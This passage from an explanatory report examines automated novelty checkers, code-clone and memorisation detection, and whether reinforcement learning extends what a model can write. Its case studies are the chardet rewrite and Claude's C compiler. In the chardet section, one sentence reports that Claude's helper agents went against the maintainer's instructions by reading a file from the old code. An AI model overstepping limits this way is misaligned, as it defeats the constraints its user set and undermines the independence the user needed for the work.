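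ClaimNov's advantage was clearer for proposals that were only partly new. It accepted 91 of the 100 hybrids, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent, and rejected only 3 percent of the disputed papers that the conference had accepted. It was worse at naming the source, ranking the right paper first for 25 hybrids, while a standard keyword ranking did so for 74.

ClaimNov hardly had to search for the original, which was always in a pool of at most 20 papers, so the 97 percent is not an estimate of how often a real search would succeed. With pools of about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 hardest disguises, down from 35. The same model also wrote the disguises and judged them.

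ClaimNov's low rate of false alarms may come partly from accepting nearly everything except close copies. In a check by hand, people read 45 of the ideas that counted as new and judged that existing papers had already done 17 of them. ClaimNov had rejected none of the 17. A model had matched 15 other ideas to existing papers. People confirmed nine of those matches, and a version of ClaimNov had rejected one of the nine ideas. That makes one rejection among 26 ideas that people considered already done and that nobody had disguised on purpose. The sample is small, only one person judged each idea, and the researchers had picked some of the ideas because their labels were in doubt.

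### Agreement with experts and reviewers

Two studies from 2025 compared novelty checkers with human judgments. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers labelled each idea as new or not new after reading the ten most relevant papers. Their checker matched the human labels on 26 of 32 test ideas. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.59, close to the 0.68 between the two researchers. Given the same ten papers, a checker using the instructions from Si's filter reached 0.52, and one using the AI Scientist's instructions reached 0.05.

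The ranking of the papers made a large difference when Shahid and colleagues ran their checker on 58 ideas that were not new, most of them taken from existing papers. The checker identified 52 of the 58 as old when it ranked papers, as it normally does, by how well they matched an idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and area of application. It identified only eight when it ranked papers by general relevance. Yet the two rankings produced lists of ten papers that had about eight in common on average, so one or two missing papers can be enough to change a verdict.

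Their definition of novelty is also generous. An idea counts as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it applies something known in a new area. A proposal to use a textbook algorithm for a new purpose would therefore count as new.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated novelty checker with the human reviewers of 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. The checker reached the same conclusion about novelty as a reviewer 75.3 percent of the time, while two reviewers of the same paper agreed only 62.8 percent of the time. This doesn't make the checker more accurate than a reviewer, because it covers methods, applications and prior work in every report and so overlaps a little with each reviewer, whereas two reviewers may write about different things. The researchers also used the same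 182 papers to design the checker's instructions, and a single model, GPT-4.1, wrote the reports, condensed the reviews and scored the agreement.

The checker also leaned toward finding papers novel. In 16.3 percent of cases it was positive about a paper's novelty when the reviewer was neutral or negative, compared with 6.7 percent between two reviewers. Agreement with reviewers is a poor measure of accuracy, because a checker and a reviewer who both miss a forgotten paper count as agreeing. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem for the disguised papers by using publication dates, but the later-published ideas in their study still depended on a model's labels.

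### When experts look for copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all proposals on topics the experts knew well, with the system that includes Si's filter. They added four proposals and ten papers that the makers of such systems had published as examples of good work. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the methods of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5.

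Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24 percent, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Another six had such a score, but it was unconfirmed because their source authors couldn't be reached. Counting them raises the share to 36 percent. In one confirmed case, the proposal followed a published method step by step but wrote "resonance graph" where the paper had "weighted adjacency matrix". Experts who had rated this proposal for novelty in an earlier study didn't notice the overlap, probably because nobody had asked them to look for a source.

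People who expect plagiarism may overestimate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. The resemblance shows only that prior work exists, not that the model recalled it.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection on 480 proposals that a model had deliberately copied from known papers. When given the source paper, two language models from 2024 recognised the copying in about 89 percent of cases. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 51 percent of the copies and GPT-4o 69 percent. If they recognised 89 percent of the sources they retrieved, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had retrieved only about 58 percent of the sources and GPT-4o about 77 percent. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin detected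 none of the 36 copies tested.

Si's filter removed only about 1 percent of proposals in this system but rejected nearly everything in the test by Liu and colleagues. In that test, a newer model did the judging, and the filter searched small pools of closely related papers. An error rate measured under one set of conditions is evidently a poor guide to the error rate under another.

### What changes when the new thing is a program

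Authors explain what is new in a paper's abstract. Most programs have no equivalent, so someone would first have to describe the program in words, and the search would depend on that description. For example, a search for "sorting three values without branches" would find plenty of prior work and suggest that AlphaDev's code for this task is old. The part that may be new is that the code omits one copy instruction, which an earlier programmer could also have left out without mentioning it anywhere.

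Checking each claim separately would still be useful, because a single verdict on the whole program wouldn't separate its known method from its apparently new shortcut. ClaimNov's weights would have to change, though, because they count a new problem twice as much as a new method, and a claim about an algorithm is mainly about the method.

Searching the code itself can also miss earlier work. A search for matching text can miss a program with renamed variables, and comparing outputs doesn't show whether two programs use the same method, because all correct sorting programs produce the same output. Much code is also hard to search because it is in companies' private repositories, on abandoned websites, or in products distributed only as machine code. If a private program already used a method, the claim that nobody knew it is false, though it may still be true that nobody had published it.

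Searches can be much better in some narrow areas. Matrix multiplication has a catalogue of schemes, and a computer can list all very short sorting programs. Few other kinds of program have anything comparable.

One way to deal with an incomplete search is to state what it covered. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, use the term "qualified novelty" for statements that are new relative to a particular set of papers, in their case about 66 to 71. They considered a check against the whole literature intractable, and even this limited one cost about $3 per statement. When they asked a model for accurate statements, judges found a new effect in 69 percent of those it wrote from memory, but in only 36 percent of those it wrote after reading the papers. The model may have been more original without the papers, but it may also have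 been repeating work outside the set.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

Suppose that 40 of 100 novelty claims have prior work, and that a search finds it in 90 percent of those cases. The search refutes 36 claims and misses four. If it never rejects a claim that is really new, 64 claims pass, and four of them, or about 6 percent, are still old. In general, if p is the share of claims with prior work and s the share of that work the search finds, then

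share of passing claims that are old = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table shows how this changes. The 51 and 69 percent columns use the rates Gupta and Pruthi measured for models with a search tool, and the last column uses ClaimNov's rate for disguised papers in small pools.

| Claims with prior work | Search finds 51% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
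| 40% | 25% | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 70% | 53% | 42% | 19% | 7% |

The share of results that were already published matters as much as the quality of the search. Google DeepMind's agent correctly answered 13 Erdős problems, and nine of them (about 70 percent) already had published solutions. At that rate, if a search finds 90 percent of prior work, nearly one in five of the results that appear new will still be old. The share already published is probably far lower for famous problems.

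The search's contribution is easier to see in odds. In the first example, the odds that a claim is old are 40 to 60 before the search. An empty search multiplies them by 1 − s, which is 0.1, and leaves 4 to 60. With a find rate of 69 percent, it multiplies them by only 0.31. If searches did as badly as ClaimNov did on the 26 ideas that people judged already done, an empty result would be almost no evidence that a claim is new, because the share of old claims would fall only from 40 to 39 percent.

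False alarms also raise the share of old claims among those that pass. If the search in the first example also wrongly rejected half of the new claims, only 30 new claims would pass along with the four old ones, and the old share would rise from 6 to 12 percent.

A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each find 70 percent of prior work together find 91 percent. Two searches of the same database are not independent, because both miss whatever the database lacks. This limit is especially serious for programs. If 30 percent of the relevant earlier code is private, no outsider can find more than 70 percent of it. If 40 percent of the claims were old before the search, at least about 17 percent of those that pass would still be old, however long the search went on.

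## How can one tell whether a model copied code from its training data?

A literature search can find prior work, but it can't show whether the system copied its program from that work or produced it independently. The most direct evidence of copying is generated code that matches code in the training data. Some matching methods count only identical text, while others also count copies with new names, changed statements or a different structure. Looser methods catch more of the disguised copies, but they also match more programs that were written independently.

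### Four types of code clone

Researchers call pieces of code that resemble each other clones. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use the standard division into four types:

| Type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spacing, layout and comments | `gcd` with a comment added |
| 2 | also names, fixed values and data types | `gcd` and `common` |
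| 3 | also some statements | `common` with an extra line that prints each step |
| 4 | all of the code, as long as it does the same job | `gcd` and `hcf` |

The examples are Python functions that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a

def common(m, n):
    while n:
        m, n = n, m % n
    return m

def hcf(small, large):
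    return hcf(large % small, small) if small else large
```

All three use the dividing version of Euclid's method. Given 48 and 18, `gcd` replaces them with 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and returns 6. `hcf` makes the same three divisions but calls itself instead of running a loop.

A simple way to compare them is to cut the code into tokens (names, numbers, keywords and symbols) and count the overlapping runs of three tokens that two functions share. Without its first line, `gcd` has 14 tokens and therefore 12 runs. The first is `while b :`, the second `b : a`, the third `: a ,` and so on. To normalize the names, replace each of them with N. This turns both `gcd` and `common` into

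```
while N : N , N = N , N % N return N
```

| Runs shared with `gcd` | Names as written | Names normalized |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| `hcf` | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The two runs that `hcf` shares are `N , N` and `N % N`, which occur in many programs. Someone who relied on these checks would recognise `common` as a renamed copy but would think `hcf` was unrelated code, even though it uses the same method.

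### Searching the training text

The strictest method searches the training data for identical text. That data can run to trillions of tokens, so reading all of it for every query would take far too long. The search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", the last two entries are "to be" and "to be or not to be". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a search can find them by repeatedly halving it. For a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings, and the engine counts a phrase's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds.

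*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this engine to trace a model's output back to its training data. For each word in the output, the tool finds the longest passage that starts at that word and also occurs in the training data. It then discards passages that lie inside longer ones. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an answer about the singer Celine Dion breaks up into passages such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

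An exact search would find `gcd` if it were in the training data. It would miss `common`, because every second or third token is a changed name. Gurioli and colleagues consider exact search inadequate for generated code because models often adapt names to the user's program.

Outsiders also can't run such a search for most commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. They can search public code instead, assuming the model learned from much of it. Another approach uses the probabilities a model assigns to code. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) describes a method by Yang and others that compares how well the model predicts the code with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Code that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict may be memorised. This can suggest recall, but it doesn't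 identify a source.

### Fingerprints, tokens and trees

Universities have long had a similar problem with students who copy homework and change a few names. MOSS, a widely used detector, relies on a technique called winnowing. It removes comments and spaces, cuts the code into overlapping pieces of a few characters, and converts each piece into a number called a hash. Identical pieces always get the same hash. To save space, it keeps only the smallest hash in each group of neighbours as a fingerprint.

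Gurioli and colleagues used overlapping pieces of five characters, in groups of four consecutive pieces. Suppose six consecutive pieces have the hashes 52, 31, 64, 17, 90 and 45. The groups are (52, 31, 64, 17), (31, 64, 17, 90) and (64, 17, 90, 45). The smallest hash in each group is kept as a fingerprint, and here it is always 17, so one fingerprint represents all six pieces. Four consecutive pieces cover eight characters, so two programs that share any eight characters in a row share a complete group and therefore at least one fingerprint. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints near it, and the rest can still match.

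Winnowing takes time in proportion to the amount of code searched, which makes it impractical for billions of files. Gurioli and colleagues therefore trained a small model to pick the 100 snippets most similar to the query and applied winnowing only to those. In a test with 100,000 snippets and partly renamed queries, the combination ranked the true source about as well as winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4 percent better for fragments of 60 or more. They tested only Types 1 and 2, because a looser match may be generalised from many sources rather than reworked from one, which would leave no single source to find. They also note that finding a similar snippet doesn't establish that the code-generating model memorised it.

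JPlag, another plagiarism detector, ignores names and formatting and compares the remaining tokens, much as in the normalized column above. Other tools compare syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together. In a syntax tree, `a % b` is a remainder operation with two inputs, whatever their names. `gcd` and `common` have the same tree apart from the names, but `hcf` has a different tree, so this method misses `hcf` too.

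### Comparing what programs do

The loosest method is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This does match `gcd` with `hcf`, but it also matches both with the subtracting version of Euclid's method and with a program that tries every possible divisor, because all of them return 6 for 48 and 18. Matching outputs are therefore no evidence of copying when each input has only one right output.

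Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, dealt with this problem by comparing each model with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model, that had not yet gone through the training stage that included the tested functions. They used a language model to select functions with logic that the programmer might reasonably want to protect, such as business rules written directly into the code.

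Each model saw up to 250 tokens of the original file, ending with the function's first line, and had to write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if three things were true:

- The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80 percent of the inputs.
- The text of the two versions was not very similar.
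- The reference model's version did not behave like the original.

In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model's code had a completely different structure but gave the same output on 80 percent of the inputs, while the reference model's code never did.

Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions met all three conditions. Another 0.3 to 1.0 percent were near-verbatim copies that the reference model did not produce. For the largest model, text comparison missed 92.2 percent of the functions that the behaviour test flagged, and 66.9 percent of the functions it did flag did not behave like the original, often because only standard phrases or documentation matched.

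The reference models matter a great deal because one of them reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3 percent of the C functions without the extra training. It may have seen some of these earlier and worked out others. The comparison is still imperfect because the later model had more training of every kind and may simply have become better at programming. Outsiders have no such reference model for closed commercial models.

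Running the programs took two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues also tried faster substitutes. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the functions that behaved differently, the best language-model judge caught 68 percent of those that behaved the same. Comparing text caught 26 to 29 percent, and comparing syntax trees also caught a smaller share than the judge did. But only about 2 percent of the functions in this test behaved the same, so out of 10,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98.

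### How often models copy

The best-known early measurement is GitHub's (2021) study of its coding assistant, Copilot. Nearly 300 employees used an early version in their daily work, and it made 453,780 suggestions for Python code. A filter picked out the 473 suggestions that overlapped with the training data by at least 60 tokens, which is about six lines. Removing near-repeats left 185. The researcher set aside 144 of these because they were repetitive, were standard lists such as the prime numbers, or solved a task that leaves a programmer few choices, and counted the remaining 41 as recitations. That is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that an employee used Copilot. GitHub (2023) later reported that fewer than 1 percent of suggestions matched public code, and that the matches were unevenly spread.

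Deciding which matches to set aside takes some judgment. The 2021 study compares a standard way of reading a Wikipedia list to the sentence "I'm taking out the trash", which nobody would call a quotation. Very short programs are an extreme case. For example, many of the shortest sorting kernels for three values are so alike that two people working separately could easily write almost the same one.

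Newer models can copy much more. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, gave 13 models 186 tasks, each of which was to write a complete software project from a description. Every project already existed on GitHub, but the models had no internet access. For each task, Ding and colleagues cut the generated code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated

overlap = runs that also occur in the original project / all runs in the generated code

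| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight others | 11% to 33% | 0 | 0 |

On 16 percent of the tasks, more than half of Claude Fable 5's code matched the original in runs of 12 tokens. The task descriptions alone are unlikely to explain this, because all 13 models received the same descriptions and eight never matched on more than a third of their code. Recall is the most likely explanation. The figures could be too low, because the test compares each program with only one project and would probably miss copies in which names had been changed.

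Copying did little to raise success rates. Claude Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on the tasks with more than 50 percent overlap than on the others. Claude Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher, but with 25 such tasks, that is a difference of only two or three successes.

These rates can't be compared directly with those in the Copilot study, because Copilot was completing employees' everyday work, while the 2026 tasks were to write programs that were already public. In both cases the researchers measured what models wrote under particular conditions, and a model may have memorised far more than it writes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sequences in their training data.

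Models mostly copy code that occurs many times. All 41 recitations in the Copilot study appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them in more than 100. In the study by Meeus and colleagues, functions whose behaviour models reproduced had on average 83 close relatives in the training data, compared with 14 for functions they didn't reproduce. This is somewhat reassuring for novelty claims, because widely published code is easier to find in a search for prior work. But models can memorise rare code too. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models had memorised mainly licence texts, but also documentation, data structures and some unique snippets.

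### The chardet rewrite

A 2026 dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, depended partly on a similarity score. Mark Pilgrim published the library in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it in five days and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the much freer MIT licence. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that Pilgrim objected, saying the maintainers had no right to do this because they had ample exposure to the original code.

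Blanchard defended the rewrite with results from JPlag, which he had run on many pairs of versions. These are three of them:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

The middle row shows that a low average can be misleading. Blanchard carried the detection code over into version 6.0.0 unchanged, and he says that version was still a derivative of the older one. The average fell to 3.30 percent because he added a lot of other code. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated automatically, while version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. The average of 0.04 percent is therefore weak evidence. The maximum is better because it appears to measure the match against the smaller program.

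The matches are more informative than either percentage. JPlag found three, totalling 47 tokens. One is a block of import statements, another sets up the command line, and the third pairs a list of language codes with a series of unrelated settings that happens to have the same token pattern. A winnowing tool found somewhat more, including a similar way of counting zero bytes and a similar table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any encoding detector would need these. On this evidence, version 7.0.0 is not a Type 1 or Type 2 copy, and there is little sign of Type 3 copying.

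Copying of a program's design is harder to rule out than copying of its text. Claude's training data includes chardet, and Blanchard found that Claude could describe the old design in detail without looking anything up. The description left out several components and invented names for values that have no names in the real code. Claude had apparently retained the design better than the text, and a model that has done so could reproduce the design in code that shares no long run of tokens with the original. Claude's helper agents also violated Blanchard's instructions by reading a 567-line file from the old version, but only after Claude had finished the new detection engine.

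Corbet explains that a similarity score can't settle whether code was copied. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, the score would be low, but most people would still say the translation derived from the original. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, nevertheless saw no basis for requiring the new version of chardet to keep the old licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material from earlier versions in it.

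Blanchard's strongest argument is about the design. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running score, while version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages that narrow down the candidates. He compared the new design with three other encoding detectors, including Google's and IBM's, and found that all of them rule out impossible encodings first and then rank the rest by statistics. This supports his claim that the design didn't have to come from the old chardet, but it also means the general method was already known. Blanchard claims only that the code is independent, which doesn't require a new method.

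### Claude's C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, presented a compiler for the programming language C that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written in two weeks. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it cost just under $20,000 and is 100,000 lines long. The compiler can build the Linux operating system.

Carlini calls the compiler a "clean-room implementation" and explains that Claude had no internet access. The term usually means that one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program. Cutting off the internet prevents a model from looking up existing compilers, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about them in training.

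Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, examined the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it a "competent textbook implementation" and writes, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He recognised the overall design from LLVM, and terms such as GetElementPtr, LLVM's name for an instruction that calculates where an item is stored. The name is better evidence of recall than the instruction, because any C compiler has to calculate such addresses but doesn't have to use that name.

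Lattner also writes that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC, another widely used compiler, into Rust. He gives no measurement of this, and the usual tools would help little. LLVM and GCC are written mostly in C and C++, so even a close translation would share few runs of tokens with them. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the same model, Opus 4.6, never exceeded 33 percent overlap with an original project. This is consistent with the model reproducing designs more readily than text, though tests on other programs can't show how it wrote this one. Lattner mentions that other people had found closer resemblances, including standard header files and utility code.

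Some of the familiar design came from Carlini, who specified in advance how the compiler should represent programs internally. To find errors during development, he compiled most of Linux with GCC and the remaining files with Claude's compiler, then checked whether the result worked. This gave Claude information about GCC's behaviour but not access to its code.

The faults in the compiler suggest that Claude didn't simply reproduce a finished one. Carlini reports that the code it generates runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, cites a test on randomly generated programs in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. He considers it more sophisticated than a student's course project but nowhere near GCC or LLVM's C compiler.

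## Did the system find the program, or did it already know it?

A model can recall a method and write it out in new code, and comparing texts won't reveal this. Researchers look for this kind of recall by checking what a model could already do before a particular stage of training, or by removing a method from its knowledge and seeing whether it can find the method again.

### Measuring what a base model can already do

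A base model learns from a large share of all published code before it undergoes reinforcement learning, which AI companies often credit with teaching models to find new solutions by trial and error. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to write programs that the base model would sometimes have written, a surprising program may derive from that published code. If the base model would never have written the program, trial and error is a more plausible source.

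To find out, researchers compare the two models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With exactly k attempts per problem, the figure would be noisy. They therefore generate a larger number n of programs, count the c correct ones, and calculate how likely a random choice of k programs is to include at least one of these:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

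Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. If 2 of 10 programs are correct and k is 5, there are 252 choices, and 56 of them contain only failures. The result is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Using the observed success rate of 2 in 10 directly gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, but estimates made this way are too low on average.

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and training raises the success rate on A to 90 percent but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 11 percent and the trained model 45 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, and the trained model solves only A.

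In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal on every benchmark they tried. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling.

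The results for code followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues tested two trained models on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. One model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had practised on 12,000 programming problems. The other was DeepCoder-14B, then the strongest openly available coding model trained this way. Code is better evidence than mathematics here, because a model can guess a number but will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests by luck. However, neither code model had started from a raw base model. DeepCoder started from a model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions, so this experiment shows only what the last round of reinforcement learning added.

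Pass@k also counts any correct program, whatever its method, so a base model could pass the tests with a slow but familiar method where the trained model uses a clever one. Yue and colleagues addressed this by measuring how well the base model could predict the trained model's answers word by word. The trained model's answers resembled those the base model was most likely to give. This is direct evidence that the reasoning was already familiar to the base model, but they checked only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

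### When the base model never succeeds

One reason reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's reach is that the training method GRPO scores each program relative to its group. If every program in the group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model gets no help with the problems that would extend its abilities.

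Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this by using problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen a program in it. In one group of problems, the factory must accept only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none.

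Training with the usual all-or-nothing reward achieved nothing, as expected. When Sun and colleagues instead rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved a little and then stopped improving. Starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked. For about 450 training steps the model still solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems, but then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

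This is the clearest case of training a model to write programs that were out of its practical reach, though it doesn't show that the model's original chance of writing them was zero. No success in 12,800 attempts is hard to reconcile with an average success rate above about 1 in 4,300, but it is compatible with any lower rate. The training run produced roughly 350,000 programs during those 450 steps. The model may also have already known the method and learned to express it in a new language. Sun and colleagues compare the factories to finite-state automata, simple machines that computer science textbooks use for recognising patterns.

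The recipe did not work on a harder group of Manufactoria problems, where the model's score stayed at zero even with partial credit. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had practised separately, solving 60 to 70 percent of some combined problems that it had almost never solved before. It still failed on special cases that need a different kind of solution, such as a ball that bounces in a perfectly repeating path.

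Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a paper from earlier in 2025 that reported that prolonged training produced gains beyond the base model on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. They find much of the evidence for such gains hard to interpret because it comes from training on large mixtures of problems, where one can't tell which skill a model gained or why.

By 2026 researchers had a better idea of why the two sides got different results. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic evaluator, does make some previously unsolvable problems solvable. But the model gradually loses the ability to solve others, and these losses hide the gains in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*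 (2026) offers an explanation of how practice on easy problems can make hard ones solvable. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice raises each step to 90 percent, it succeeds about once in three, without having learned any new step.

Cai and colleagues also reported gains beyond the base model, but with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the teacher wrote worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the student's ability. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve. Such gains don't settle whether a method is new, because the teacher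 may have recalled it.

Some researchers remain sceptical. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's answers but not its internal representation of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This measurement is narrow and doesn't contradict the Manufactoria result. Overall, ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and getting much further requires partial credit, a teacher or some other addition. All these experiments use problems that people can already solve, so at best they show a model finding something that is new to it.

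### A chance of 1 in 10,000

Someone who doubts a novelty claim may object that the base model could have written the same program. How much this proves depends on how often the base model would do so. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 per attempt. In a run of 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing the program at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. The base model "could have written it", then, but someone who asked for the program once would almost certainly not get it. A program with a chance of 1 in a million also appears in 63 percent of runs if each run has a million attempts. For any chance above zero, however small, some number of attempts will do.

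| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 1% |

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same point mathematically. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, which the paper calls trivial. A language model normally gives every next token at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of writing almost any program. Yue and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, as many users do, and this reduces the chance of many programs to exactly zero. Whether a base model can write a given program can therefore depend on this sampling setting.

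Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even a program that picked tokens at random would hit on the right answer, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. This is a fair defence of their own result, but it doesn't help a critic who has no such figure for the number of attempts needed. DeepMind's brute-force search for short sorting programs covered about 10³² candidates. A generator that picked among them at random would have about a 1 in 10³² chance of producing AlphaDev's code on each attempt, which is no reason to say that it already knew the code.

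The number of attempts the base model needs to write the program is more informative. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning deserves little credit for finding the program. If it needs a million, the main difficulty is picking out the one good program, which the evaluator did. The number doesn't show where the base model got the program, since it may write a program often because it memorised it or because the problem is easy.

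### Models trained on old text

AlphaDev learned to sort without any human code, which nearly rules out recall. A useful language model needs a lot of training text, but its developers can leave out everything written after a certain date. If the model then produces something that people discovered later, it can't have recalled the discovery.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also tested several models of this kind on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years later. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and the models had 100 attempts at each task.

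The models solved some tasks, and larger models solved more, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The model wasn't recalling Python code, but nobody would claim the program is new either.

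They call such models "contamination-free by construction", where contamination means that the answer to a test problem is in the training data or in something the system can look up. Their own model shows how hard this is to achieve. It can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because the filter for later material missed some documents. A scanned book with the wrong date, or an old text with a modern introduction, is enough to let later material in. The conversational version also learned from conversations with a current Claude model.

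*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Failure to answer such questions is evidence against a leak only if the model can answer questions about earlier events. A similar check for algorithms would have to include some published before the cutoff.

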